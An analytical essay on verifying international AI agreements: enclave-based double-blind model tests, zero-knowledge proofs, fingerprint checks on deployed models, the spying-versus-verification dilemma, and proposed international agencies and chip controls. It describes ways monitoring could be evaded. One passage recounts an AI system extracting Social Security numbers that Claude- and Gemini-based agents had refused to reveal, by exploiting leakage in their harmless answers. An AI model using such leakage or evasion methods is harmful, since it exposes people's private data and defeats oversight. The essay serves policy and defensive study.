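The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

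In the 2024 test, GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's confidential tests. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Harack writes that the method "could be applied at scale today". OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* is more cautious and acknowledges that the test did not achieve the main goal of protecting both sides' real assets.

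A second demonstration came much closer to that goal. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that outsiders tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, used unpublished questions about dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers.

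The evaluators still had to trust Google in three ways. The enclave was in Google's cloud, Google's services signed and checked the attestation, and some of Google's code stayed secret because rewriting it would have taken too long. AVERI knew about the secret code and accepted it. A rival state probably would not accept a similar arrangement, because A would own the building, supply part of the code and vouch for the evidence. The model also ran on a single chip, while Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need clusters of chips.

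### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, A could convince B that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, A could prove that the model with a given fingerprint gave particular answers to particular questions. A's computer would use the secret weights to produce the proof, and B would check it using the fingerprint, questions and answers. B would not have to trust A's chips, because the check relies on mathematics.

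Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs took so much computing power that they suited only narrow uses in AI. Researchers are trying to reduce the computing power needed. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, proposes proving a language model's computation one layer at a time. MIRI would switch its design to zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical.

Zero-knowledge proofs would not help with every question. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites limits on how short a proof can be when the computation has to consult an outside source. These limits could be a problem for a test in which human experts judge the answers. A proof that the model passed also does not show that the test was any good.

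### Is the deployed model the one that passed?

Suppose state A has promised to use only models that pass a joint test showing that they cannot help someone make a biological weapon. State B wants to confirm this without seeing the weights.

Both sides approve the test code and inspect the enclave. A then loads the weights, and B loads the questions. The enclave reports a pass and signs a fingerprint, F, of the weights, code and settings it used.

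Weeks later, B picks some of A's declared servers at random and sends each a new random number. Each server returns a signed report containing that number and the fingerprint of what it is running. If every fingerprint matches F, those servers are running the model that passed, and B has seen only short strings and signatures.

A has a good reason to cheat, because a weaker model is more likely to pass a test for dangerous abilities. If A ran a stronger, untested model on 50 of its 1,000 declared servers, B could check 45 of them at random and have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one running the wrong model, but B couldn't check servers it didn't know existed. A might also have a server running the tested model answer B's checks in place of one running the untested model. To prevent this, the signed report can include a key for the encrypted connection, so that B knows it is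 connected to the machine that produced the report.

A more ordinary problem is that developers often change a model between outside testing and release, and even a trivial change gives it a different fingerprint. A would then have to repeat the test or show that the change was small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping records that could confirm that one model is a slightly altered version of another. These would help, but a small change to the weights can sometimes have a large effect on behaviour.

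According to the same work, the basic method is nearly solved in theory, but existing hardware is probably not secure enough for use between states. Ordinary customers cannot yet make this check either. *Silent Updates* (2026) looked at nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not confirm that a company was serving the model evaluators had tested.

Even a perfect match would leave B uncertain about what the model might do in a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares this problem with the use of neutron detectors to distinguish between Soviet missiles. Experts agree on what a neutron count means, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm.

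### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley discusses a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare any training run above a certain size before it began, and a jointly run technical body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories. The agreement would only make surprises less likely, without limiting either country's progress.

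Monitors checking whether a country had broken the rules might also find out how quickly it can gather computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres its armed forces use. They could store the data and reanalyse it years later with better AI.

Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. A country that fears spying restricts the data it provides, so its rival is less certain that the country is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI can speed up this cycle because it extracts more secrets from the same data.

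The sampling formula shows how an agreement could fail even as AI tools improve. Suppose A will let B's inspectors read up to 300 records, and B needs only 230 for a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheat, so they make a deal. A then discovers that new AI tools could reconstruct its research schedule from 150 records, so it lowers the limit to 100. B's chance of detection falls to 63 per cent. Opponents in B's parliament now insist on 95 per cent, which would take about 300 records, 200 more than A will allow.

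This could happen, but it is not inevitable. If an enclave checked all 300 records and reported to B only whether they matched A's declarations, A would reveal very little. Better monitoring makes agreement easier if it reveals cheating faster than it reveals secrets, and harder if the reverse is true.

Daley also acknowledges that his hypothetical agreement would work only if both sides wanted warning. A country that expected a large lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage would have little reason to accept monitoring, however private it was.

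### Would Daley's remedies work?

Daley's first remedy is **filterability**. Monitoring systems should separate the answer to "is A complying?" from everything else, and A should be able to check what the systems collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but adds that this success does not show that a whole monitoring system could keep secrets from a hostile state.

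*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes that a language model inside an enclave examine private files and answer an outsider's questions about them. A limit on questions keeps the leak to about 80 bits per session, equivalent to 80 yes-or-no answers. That is far too little to copy a model's weights, but specifying a number up to a million takes only 20 bits, so one session could reveal the exact number of chips at each of four military sites. A year of weekly sessions could cover 208 sites.

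A language model could also leak secrets without answering a direct question about them. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's harmless answers carry some information about secrets it has refused to reveal. An AI system trained to exploit this extracted full US Social Security numbers from agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An AI inspector should therefore choose from a few fixed answers instead of writing free text.

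Filterability works best when B needs only a yes or no, as in the fingerprint example. It works badly for chip counts, because A may want to hide the same number that B wants to check. A could prove only that it has fewer than 100,000 chips, but B would then learn less about how quickly A could train a model. No filter can stop B from combining the answer with satellite images and its own spies' reports.

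The second remedy is to test doubts about the agreement as carefully as the agreement itself. Experts would try to evade the monitoring under rules agreed in advance, then publish their chances of success but not their methods. Anyone who claimed that A could hide a training run would then have to say how large a run, at what cost and with what chance of getting caught. This would expose some weak objections, but the public could not check the secret tests, and each government might distrust the other's experts. Politicians could also agree that the risk of evasion was 10 per cent and still call it intolerable.

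Daley's third remedy, joint testing before governments take firm positions, looks the most practical. The scientists who prepared the nuclear test ban took two decades, which is far too slow for AI, so he wants short cycles that could start unofficially. American and Chinese researchers could begin with a public model and invented test questions, as OpenMined did in 2024. Using no real secrets made that demonstration less convincing, but would make a joint test between rivals much easier to approve. Each side could attack the enclave and report what it found. The main risk is that a government would conceal a serious flaw to use it for spying later.

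None of this would help if B discovered a forbidden run only after A had finished it, so Daley also wants checks during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and escalating penalties, such as extra inspections or loss of market access.

### Three bodies that could run the checks

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes three international bodies that could work together.

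| Body | Who would join | What it could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency | Allies in the AI testing network at first, then other states | National rules for frontier AI, model tests and, later, data centres |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Countries that make advanced chips and countries that want to import them | A register of chips, their movements between owners and, through random audits, where they are |
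| Allied public-private partnership | The United States, its allies and AI companies | The partnership's own training facilities |

The agency would monitor compliance, promote research and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests inspections in which a state would have to account for all its large-scale AI computing, much as a nuclear plant accounts for its material. Inspections between rivals would probably need something close to AAL-4, the "treaty-grade" level of assurance.

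The best argument against the agency is that the countries with the most advanced AI might accept only weak inspections. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, found that agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union often had strong verification because each side could demand it from the other. Agreements among many countries had weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons. Supporters could reply that the United States and China could negotiate strict checks on each other while the agency inspected everyone else. Argentina and Brazil already combine mutual inspections with those of the IAEA. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also concludes that some possible AI agreements would be about as easy to verify as similar past agreements.

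An agency could start with methods that need no treaty. Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. Krawec gave a "high" feasibility rating to a public database of research papers, company announcements, patents and chip shipments, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by developers on incidents and outside audits received a "medium" rating. Complete lists of the hardware in each data centre received a "low" rating, because only a central body with legal powers could demand them.

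These are one researcher's ratings of how easily each tool could be introduced, not of how much cheating it would catch. The database would be easy to build but on its own would rarely reveal a secret training run. A hardware list would be much more useful and much harder to get. Krawec proposes combining sources, as the IAEA does, so that a shipping record might expose a false declaration. Krawec also proposes an international research programme on verification that would bring American and Chinese researchers together, perhaps within an existing body such as the OECD's Global Partnership on AI.

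**The chips agreement** would give countries a stronger reason to cooperate, because those that did not meet the agency's standards could not import advanced chips. Critics could object that this would push excluded countries to make their own chips, which would end the pressure once they succeeded. Belfield replies that chip production is unusually concentrated. Many steps have only one to three companies in the world, whereas each type of equipment covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The agreement could therefore be enforced for some years, but it would also give a few governments great power over everyone else. Countries that lost access to Fable in June 2026 may be reluctant to give other governments more control over their access to AI.

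Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest a way to limit that power. Each chip would have a secure processor that blocked forbidden computations, such as a training run above an agreed size, and disabled the chip if someone tampered with it. Several countries would have to approve any change to the rules, and the design would be public. The system would prevent violations as well as detect them. But a flaw in the processor, or a majority of hostile governments, could stop a country's AI from working.

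Both proposals also depend on computing power remaining the main source of progress. Belfield accepts that they would be much less attractive if developers found ways to do more with fewer chips, or to spread a training run across many small sites.

**The allied partnership** would train frontier models in shared, heavily guarded facilities and offer access to chips as a reason to join. Members could watch every training run there but would learn nothing about China's AI development, which China might speed up in response. Belfield argues that projects run by a single company or country would be less legitimate and less secure, and he leaves room for agreements with adversaries at the end of the process. Leaving them until then could be a mistake, because if the partnership gained a large lead, its members would have less reason to accept monitoring. Daley expects no deal in that situation.

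Smaller allies would also need to know what would happen if they quarrelled with Washington. If each member kept a copy of the weights, none could easily lose access to the model, but spies would have more places to steal it from. Keeping all the copies in the United States would make them easier to protect, but it would leave the other members as exposed to an American order as Anthropic's foreign customers were in June.
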